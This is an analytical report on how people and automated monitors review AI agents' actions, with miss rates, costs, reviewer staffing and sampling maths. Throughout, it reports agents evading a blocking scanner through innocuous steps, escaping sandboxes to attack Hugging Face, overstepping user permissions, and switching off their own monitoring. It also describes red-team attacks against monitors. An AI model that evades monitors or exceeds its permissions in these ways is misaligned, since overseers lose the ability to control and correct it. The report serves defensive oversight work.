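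Studies of public code projects give mixed results on how often people review AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public AI projects from 224 organisations, found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Some of the apparent neglect of AI-written code may therefore reflect who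 submits it and where.

### What should the reviewer look at?

A company can ask people to check an agent's individual actions, its plan, its finished result or its complete runs. These checks take different amounts of time, and a violation that is obvious in one can be invisible in another.

| What people review | What they can see | What they can miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | One tool call before it runs | Earlier steps, combined effects and sometimes what the call will do | About 8 seconds in Yan's experiment |
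| Plan | The intended approach before work starts | Anything the agent later encounters or decides | Anthropic gives rejection rates but no times |
| Finished result | The email, report or code | Actions that left no trace in it | He and colleagues measured elapsed time, which includes waiting |
| Sampled run | All the recorded steps in order | Runs outside the sample and anything the log lacks | Minutes for a short run, many hours for a long one |

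Reviewing single actions can stop an email before it goes out, but the approval prompt may not give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the user can't see from the prompt.

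Careful review takes much longer than quick approval. At eight seconds each, 100 emails take about 13 minutes to approve. If the reviewer compares each one with the customer database, and this takes two minutes per email, the same 100 emails take more than three hours. A company that counts approvals without specifying what the reviewer must check will probably get the quick approvals.

A plan lets the reviewer correct the agent before it has done any work. In the email case, the plan might have been to look up the customer, ask the courier, draft a reply and send it. Most people would reasonably approve that. The second customer's address appeared only when the agent carried out the plan, so reviewing the plan would not have caught it. Plans are more useful for catching a misunderstood task or a tool that the agent doesn't need.

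Most people already know how to judge finished results, and the reviewer can leave the agent alone until it is done. Just over half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check the result afterwards, while 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent as it works, so some do both. Reviewing code can take a lot of time. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time checking suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

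An agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving any sign in the code it delivers, and developers who review code carefully do not make up for this by watching the agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit agent actions. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were more careful about some actions, including access to sensitive files and destructive commands. Even so, a company with good code review should not assume that it knows much about what its agents did along the way.

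By reading a sample of runs, reviewers can see how an agent's steps fit together, but only after the run is over, and most runs go unread. The main advantage is that a random sample lets the company estimate how often violations occur, including kinds nobody thought to write a prompt for.

How people choose which runs to read therefore matters. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents a week. People read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read about one in every one to two million overall. Automated filters and AI-written summaries determine which 50 people read. This is a sensible way to find serious cases,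 but to learn how many violations the monitors missed, people would also have to read some unflagged transcripts.

A random sample without violations supports only a limited claim. If a share q of runs contain a violation, the chance of finding none in n random runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, the sample size that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends before anyone claims that a type of task needs no review. To support a claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 breaks the rules, a company would need about 3,000 clean reviews, or 1,000 hours of reading at 20 minutes each.

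The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every violation in the runs they read. If they notice only half, 3,000 clean reviews support a limit of one violation in 500 runs. If they notice 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit is about one in 136. A careful auditor should notice much more, but a company will not know how much more until it measures its auditors' detection rate.

A team could measure how many violations its reviewers catch by planting known ones among the agent runs and counting how many the reviewers find, as Anthropic did. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that they can lead to overestimates of detection, so a team that misses half of the planted violations probably misses at least half of the real ones.

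## How much review can automated monitors take over?

An automated monitor can check far more actions than any team of reviewers could read, and its performance doesn't drop from fatigue after 50 prompts. Whether it can replace human reviewers depends largely on how many violations it misses, which is much harder to measure than how many it catches.

### From a cheap check to a person

Large monitoring systems usually work in stages. A quick check screens everything and passes on whatever looks doubtful, a stronger and slower model examines those cases, and a person sees only what remains. Many false alarms from the first check are acceptable because each one uses only a little more computing.

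In rough outline, Anthropic's auto mode permission check for Claude Code exempts actions the company considers low-risk, such as reading files or editing code inside the project. For most other actions, a model gives a yes-or-no verdict before the action runs, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning through the case. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and has to find another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to decide.

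Anthropic tested a quick check, followed by a second check of the actions it flagged, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. If nearly all the calls were harmless, the second check reduced about 850 false blocks to 40. But in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Any later stage that can clear a case carries this risk, because it can't catch what the first stage let through and may wrongly clear some of what the first stage flagged.

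A false-block rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a run. If false blocks were independent, a run with 100 checked actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found some kind of block in about 10% of its sessions. Users can probably tolerate false blocks, since the agent usually needs only one retry after each. The same rate would matter much more if every false alert went to a person.

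### Blocking single actions and reading whole runs

Auto mode's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and removes the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Adding both back made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions.

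In the email case, a monitor with this design would receive the staff member's instruction and the finished email, but not the database result, so it could not detect that the address in the email belonged to another customer. A monitor that reads finished runs could check the address against the database result, but too late to stop the email.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked alone for long periods. When a scanner blocked one of its attempts, the model bypassed the block through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and can pause the run for the user to inspect.

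OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. In one miss, the model tried to kill every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out. That low rating seems partly due to luck, so the absence of severe misses in a small test is only mildly reassuring.

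### How often Anthropic's monitor misses

Anthropic has published four miss rates for auto mode. They come from different versions of the monitor, so the differences between them don't show a trend.

| Test | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes (March 2026) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out (March 2026) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers (August 2026) | 1,053 | 11% |
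| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements (August 2026) | Not stated | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the best guide to ordinary use, although it rests on only about nine misses. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out violations that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the pull request's history.

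In the tester study, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). Anthropic also compared the monitor's decisions with the testers' command by command. The monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the monitor allowed. Testers therefore refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked and 5% of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. A company should not assume that a hurried approver will make up for a monitor's misses, because the same cases may be difficult for both.

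Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version's miss rate on them would be about 8%, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

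Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

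The percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran equally many sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. If 63 of the flagged sessions in each group contained serious harm, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of flagged harm was the same. Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

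A model graded how severe each harm was and whether the user had asked for it. If that model tended to miss the same harms as auto mode's monitor, it would undercount the harms that the monitor had let through. Anthropic reports no check of these grades against human judgment. The gap held at every severity level, so it is unlikely to depend on the choice of threshold, but this does not address either problem. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the tester study, in which people and the monitor judged the same commands.

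A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is only weak evidence that auto mode prevents hijacking through planted instructions. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of several Claude models succeeded. But with no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so fewer than one success in 720 attempts would be expected anyway. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

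### OpenAI's monitoring before and after July

OpenAI's March 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* describes a monitor that afterward reviews what an agent saw, reasoned and did. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had checked tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, that is about one such alert in 20,000 runs, few enough for people to read them all.

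So few alerts could mean that violations were rare or that the monitor missed many. OpenAI's main evidence that violations were rare was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. But employees can report only what they notice, and a monitor should find obvious violations more easily than subtle ones.

The 99.9% figure also covered only coding. Outside researchers later tested the monitoring for three weeks, with access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the monitoring covered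 roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. Both coverage figures may be right, because the agents did more than coding. OpenAI has told METR that it fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes.

Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, explains that the attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where these monitors were not switched on. A better monitor would therefore have made no difference there.

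OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and divided it into four layers, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal calculations for suspicious patterns as it generates text. Next, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

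NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer model, skipping the probes. The reviewer checks these at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent could work without review.

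The highest-priority alerts page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because it keeps the agent from continuing through a long investigation of an unclear alert.

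OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

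A real incident in September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration fault, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had needed nine days to connect its agents to the attack in July. The September incident shows that an alert can reach a person during a run, but one quick detection does not show how often the system misses.

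By November, the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Maintaining that coverage may take continued work, because agents now set up some of the systems in which other agents run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two agents that weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering tasks. In one case the monitor kept recording problems but stopped alerting anyone. OpenAI also found several cases where an agent had launched a new deployment with monitoring off. It has updated Auto-review, which checks all internal Codex use, to block such changes. A company therefore has to check regularly that its monitor is running and that somebody receives the alerts, as well as testing how well the monitor recognises violations.

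### Google DeepMind's plan

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for policing the agents it uses in its own research. Kahn (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that the plan is also meant to help other AI companies. The safeguards become stricter as models become more capable. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), a company can begin by evaluating what its agents do, then add monitoring and alerts, and eventually build systems that can limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time.

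The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes four levels of detection and three levels of response. The detection methods include reading agents' reasoning, checking their actions and inspecting the model's internal activity. The responses range from alerts after the event to access control and shutdown. DeepMind has tried a prototype monitor on one million coding-agent tasks. It reads the agents' runs after the fact, and the problems it found pointed to overzealous agents rather than malicious ones. That fits Anthropic's experience, but a monitor is also more likely to notice an agent that oversteps openly than one that hides what it is doing.

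Tying safeguards to capability lets a company prepare them before it needs them, whereas OpenAI extended its coverage after an attack. This approach depends on the company recognising in time that a model has become more capable. OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

### What monitoring costs

Suppose a first check costs c₁ per exchange and passes a share e of exchanges to a second check that costs c₂. The average cost is then

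$$c_1 + e \cdot c_2$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives figures for such a system at Anthropic. In an earlier version, the first check was a model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, most of it for the first check. The current version uses a probe for the first check and passes on about 5.5%. A probe adds almost no compute because it reuses calculations that the monitored model has already made. In one example in the paper, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. The average therefore falls to about 0.055 units, which matches the reported eightfold saving.

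People often cite this work for the claim that monitoring overhead has fallen from over 20% to about 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* confirms these figures, reporting 23.7% for the first generation and roughly 1% for the new one. Cunningham and colleagues put the new system's overhead at 3.5% of the old one's, which works out to about 0.8%.

However, these classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't check whether an agent had permission to send an email. The 1% is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the 0.05% rate of false refusals comes from a month of traffic on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a cheaper model, the same second check would probably add more than 1%.

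OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring for agents uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between kinds of work. At that rate, a company that spends $100,000 a month running agents would spend another $20,000 monitoring them. The figure is higher than Anthropic's 1%, probably in part because OpenAI's later stages read long sequences of reasoning and actions, and because some of its activity skips the first-stage probes. Long records may also make these probes harder to build. Google's probes for Gemini pass about 8% of traffic to a stronger model, and according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys such systems, the hardest part was getting the probes to work on long inputs as well as short ones.

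A monitor that blocks actions also delays each one. In *CT0* (2026), a two-stage check sent only 21 of 236 cases of risky agent behaviour to the stronger model. It took 133 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for the stronger model alone. In a review of Java code, the same approach sent 89 of 251 cases to the stronger model, and the average fell only from 616 to 335 milliseconds. The saving is largest when most activity is plainly harmless, as it is for most agents. But doubtful cases take longer than with the stronger model alone, because they go through both checks.

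### Shared blind spots and unreadable reasoning

Many monitors come from the same developer as the agent, and some are the same model. If both learned from similar data, the monitor may accept the reasoning that led the agent astray, as Wijk and colleagues suspected of GPT-5.6 Sol. A deceptive model might also protect copies of itself that it monitors.

One answer is to combine monitors that work differently. An OpenAI employee who worked on the March system defended using its strongest model as a monitor, saying that most of the misbehaviour was overeagerness to finish a task and that other monitors, including older models, also read every run. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that variety helps. On attempts to extract weapons information, a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the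 probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. It is unclear whether this carries over to agents that overstep their permissions, and a combination of monitors can still miss what none of them was trained to find.

Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, work well only if that reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better general training and some changes in model design improved models' ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

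AI models may already be getting harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay, notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss to a new design technique called recurrent depth, but the essay questions this. Whatever the cause, a low number of alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for Sol.

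A monitor that reads only actions, like Anthropic's, does not depend on readable reasoning. But it would probably have missed Anthropic's research model, because only that model's reasoning triggered the alarm. Anthropic therefore describes monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Probes are another fallback, though OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

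The developers also reply that monitoring was never meant to be the main protection. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, in which the company says that the main protection in large-scale customer use is the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. OpenAI values monitoring mainly for making misbehaviour more visible. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind similarly told Axios that alignment is the first line of defence and that extra layers are still useful. This is a reasonable reply to the criticism that monitors are imperfect, but it helps auditors less, because they rely on monitors and records to find out whether the model behaved as intended.

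### Estimating what the monitor missed

Reading a monitor's alerts doesn't reveal how many cases it missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may be detected only after long observation. It adds that blocking an action limits what the company can learn about what the model would have done.

The direct method is to have people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a company's email agent completes 100,000 runs in a month. The monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 40 violations. They then read 2,000 of the other 99,000, chosen at random, and find two more. If n is the number of runs read, k the violations found in them and N the number of unflagged runs, the estimated number of misses is

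$$N \times \frac{k}{n} = 99{,}000 \times \frac{2}{2{,}000} = 99$$

The monitor would then have caught 40 of about 139 violations, or 29%. The company could not have learned this from the 40 confirmed alerts, which might have seemed like a good result for the month.

With only two violations in the sample, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 12 misses to 358, so the monitor may have caught as many as 77% of the violations or as few as 10%. Reviewers can also miss violations. If they notice only half of the violations they read, the best estimate of the monitor's misses doubles to 198, and its catch rate falls to 17%.

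Even if all 2,000 runs were clean, there could still be up to about 149 violations among the unflagged ones, so the company could claim only that the monitor catches at least 21% of violations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten missed violations, reviewers would have to read about a quarter of the 99,000 runs, which would take around 8,500 hours at 20 minutes each. Random sampling can therefore reveal that a monitor misses many violations, but when violations are rare, showing that it misses almost none would take an impractical amount of review.

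Reviewers can learn more from the same hours by reading a larger share of the runs that the monitor nearly flagged. Suppose 4,000 runs scored just below the threshold. Reviewers could read 1,000 of those, counting each violation they find as four, and 1,000 of the remaining 95,000, counting each as 95. This often finds more missed violations and shows developers which cases to work on. But even if reviewers find no violations in the second sample, there could still be up to about 285 among the 95,000 runs.

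NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has a reviewer model, the next stage of monitoring, check a random 5% of the activity that its probes clear. If the reviewer model finds ten violations in that sample, the probes probably missed about 200 in all. This check takes little enough compute to run continuously, but it only compares the probes with another model and cannot count violations that both miss. People therefore still have to read some of the activity that both stages cleared.

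Those readers should not know what the monitor decided. A reader who knows the monitor cleared a run may read it less carefully, which makes the monitor look better than it is. A company can avoid this by mixing flagged, unflagged and planted cases and hiding their labels. It can then use the readers' detection rate on the planted cases to correct its estimate of the monitor's misses.

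## How many reviewers does a deployment need?

Reviewers get their work from two places. A monitor sends them alerts, and somebody draws runs at random so that they can find what the monitor missed. A company that can guess how many cases of each kind to expect in a day, and how long one takes, can estimate its staff:

$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{alerts} \times \text{minutes per alert} + \text{sampled runs} \times \text{minutes per run}}{\text{productive minutes per reviewer}}$$

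Productive minutes are the ones a reviewer spends on cases, which leaves out meetings, breaks and training. The number of alerts depends on the number of runs N, the base rate p, the share d of violations that the monitor catches, and the false alert rate f:

$$\text{alerts} = N \times [\,p \times d + (1 - p) \times f\,]$$

Here N × p × d is the number of real alerts, and N × (1 − p) × f is the number of false alerts.

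### An example with 100,000 runs a day

Suppose a company's email agents complete 100,000 runs a day and one run in 20,000 contains a violation. The monitor catches 89% of violations and flags 1% of harmless runs. An alert takes ten minutes to review, and a reviewer has six productive hours a day. All of these numbers are illustrative. The 89% comes from a test in which Anthropic's auto mode blocked that share of single planted commands, and it may not hold for whole runs.

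There are then five violations a day, and the monitor catches 4.45 of them on average. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,995 harmless runs, for about 1,004 alerts in total. Reviewing them takes 10,044 minutes. At 360 minutes per reviewer, the company needs 27.9 reviewers, rounded up to 28, not counting the time to review randomly selected runs.

Only four or five of the 1,004 alerts are real, so the precision (the share of alerts that are real) is 0.44%, or one in 226. Each reviewer handles about 36 alerts a day and sees a real violation roughly once every six working days. People are unlikely to stay alert under those conditions. If they recognise only half of the real alerts, the company catches about 45% of its violations instead of 89%, but the formula still gives 28 reviewers.

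If the false alert rate falls to 0.01% and everything else stays the same, the monitor raises 14 alerts a day, ten of them false. Reviewing them takes 145 minutes, or 0.4 of a reviewer. Precision rises to about 31%. Reading faster could not plausibly save as much reviewer time.

The share of violations that the monitor catches hardly affects the result. Raising it from 89% to 100% adds about half an alert a day. The formula is therefore dangerous to use alone, since by its measure a monitor that never raises an alert needs no reviewers. Changes that reduce false alerts can also let more violations through, as the second check in auto mode did. If the catch rate in the example fell from 89% to 79% while the false alert rate fell to 0.01%, the company would need about 27 fewer reviewers but miss roughly 180 more violations a year. That may be worthwhile if a typical violation is a badly worded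 email, but not if it is a stolen payment.

The company needs 28 reviewers on duty every day of the year, so if each person works 220 days, it has to employ about 47. This leaves almost no slack, since 28 people can review 1,008 alerts a day and the average is 1,004. If alerts arrived purely at random, 28 people would be too few on about 45% of days, and 30 would be enough on about 99%. Real alerts tend to come in bursts, which require more slack than 30 people provide.

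### How long does one review take?

The ten minutes matter as much as the false alert rate. Researchers who had people label the errors in agents' runs have published some times for comparison.

The shortest review time is in *Memento No More* (2025), a study that trains agents with hints from people. Someone who already knew the kind of task took about five minutes to read a failed run and identify the mistake. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which looks for made-up information in industrial workflows, spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that an AI model had flagged, which took about 20 minutes per run in a customer-service test and 30 in a data-analysis test. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) went through each run step by step, which took 30 minutes for general assistant tasks and 40 for software repairs. Four rounds of checking by other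 researchers brought the totals to about 110 minutes for assistant tasks and 120 for software repairs.

| Source of the time | Minutes per run | Reviewers needed for 1,004 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| *Memento No More* | 5 | 14 |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | 8–12 | 23–34 |
| *Counsel*, customer service | 20 | 56 |
| *Counsel*, data analysis | 30 | 84 |
| *TRAIL*, one annotator | 30–40 | 84–112 |
| *TRAIL*, with four rounds of checks | 110–120 | 307–335 |

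Ten minutes is therefore near the optimistic end, although these times may not transfer well to an audit. A reviewer with one alert and one rule to check can often stop sooner than the annotators, who were looking for several kinds of error. But the reviewer may have to open the customer database or ask the member of staff what they intended, whereas the annotators had everything they needed on one screen.

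An average also hides the difference between dismissing a false alert and investigating a real one. Suppose a false alert takes three minutes and a real violation takes four hours. At the 1% false alert rate, the company then needs about 11 reviewers instead of 28. At the 0.01% rate, it needs about three instead of 0.4, and they spend nearly all of their time on real violations. A company with a very precise monitor should be wary of an estimate of less than one reviewer.

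For long runs, people may not be able to read everything. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, which would take over three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers called unaided reading "prohibitively slow" and had an AI model propose the passages where the error might lie, which people then checked, moved or rejected. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Its labels also began as drafts by an AI model, but two people went through each complete run before settling them. This is slower, but it helps catch violations that the draft missed. If a company allows ten minutes for a run that takes three hours to read, its reviewers can in practice only check the AI model's summary.

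### What happens with too few reviewers

With 20 reviewers, the company in the example can handle 720 of its 1,004 daily alerts, so the backlog grows by about 284 a day. After 30 days it contains about 8,500 alerts, about 38 of them real. If reviewers take the oldest first, an alert that arrives on day 30 waits about 12 days.

Hiring the missing eight reviewers at that point would stop the backlog from growing but barely shrink it, because 28 reviewers can clear only about four more alerts each day than arrive. To clear the backlog within another 30 days, the company would need 36 reviewers.

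A sudden incident can do the same in an afternoon. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, the rate Anthropic has reported. Clearing them would take nearly two years. They concede that a company could speed up in an emergency. It surely would, but the staff it reassigned would be new to the work.

The backlog may also never appear. Twenty reviewers can clear all 1,004 alerts if they spend seven minutes on each instead of ten, and a manager who watches only the length of the queue would conclude that staffing was fine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, puts the limit as an inequality:

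$$V \times L \le C$$

V is the number of outputs that need review, L the time one output needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available at that depth. When V grows and C does not, reviewers tend to spend less time on each output. The evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. This is more worrying for an audit team than the example of testers who clicked through permission prompts, because patent examiners are trained specialists with no coding task to get back to.

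*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a monitor that passes five hundred actions a day to its reviewer can lead to a worse outcome than one that passes five, because routine cases use up the attention that the dangerous one needed. A reviewer with five hundred cases in six hours has 43 seconds for each. The study models fatigue instead of observing it, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

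Planted violations can reveal whether reviews have become too shallow. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report how many of these get past both the monitor and its human reviewers. They note that the US already requires something similar in airports, where screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray displays, and in clinical laboratories, which have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag.

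Organisations can avoid hurried reviews by making agents wait. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load per reviewer, and delaying work, pausing agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it paused some training environments after the incidents of July 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some high-risk environments were to stay paused until staff could review them manually.

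### How large does a random sample have to be?

The formula's other term, the sampled runs, has to cover what the monitor never flagged. If a share p of runs contain a violation, n random runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one violation, that probability must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient sample is

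$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The reading times below assume 20 minutes per run, as an illustration.

| Share of runs with a violation | Runs to sample | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000, as in the example | about 59,900 | 20,000 |
| 6 in 141,006, as in Anthropic's July review | about 70,400 | 23,500 |

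Reviewers can find common faults quickly by sampling. If one email in ten leaves out a legally required notice, one reviewer will probably find the fault within two days. A fault in one run in a hundred takes one person about three weeks to find. But at the rate of violations in Anthropic's review, one person would need nearly 18 years of reading, even if they noticed every violation.

In the example, reviewing a sample of 200 runs a day at 20 minutes each would take about 11 reviewers on top of the 28. The sample would need around 300 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and about 1,500 violations would have occurred by then. The company therefore can't rely on the sample to protect it against rare, serious faults, but the sample is still worth having because it finds common faults and puts an upper limit on how much the monitor can be missing.

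The figure of 70,400 runs applies to a continuing stream of runs with that violation rate. A random sample from Anthropic's own batch would need only about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the batch, because each clean run a reviewer removes raises the share of violations among the rest. Both figures are for finding at least one violation. Four of Anthropic's six violating runs hit the same organisation, so a reviewer who found one violation would most likely have found that incident and could easily have missed the other two runs. A sample would have to contain 95% of the batch to have a 95% chance of including the one run that published a malicious package.

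### Why six in 141,006 is not a general rate

This figure is a poor estimate of how often agents do serious harm in ordinary work, though few others exist. It comes from hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, and it counts only the six cases that the search found.

The figure varies even among tests of this type. Without the exercise that produced four of the six runs, the rate would have been about two in 141,000, and the sample would have needed about 211,000 runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, where nine of 43 runs went out of bounds, a sample of 13 would have been enough. A company has to estimate its own rate from confirmed alerts and a random sample of unflagged runs, and repeat the estimate when it changes the model, the tools or the instructions.

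### Choosing runs by risk

A company needs far fewer review hours to find a serious violation if it knows where they are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily runs send money or data outside the company, and four of the five daily violations occur among them. The rate in that group is one in 500, so a sample of about 1,500 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Reading that sample takes 500 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for the same chance when sampling from all runs.

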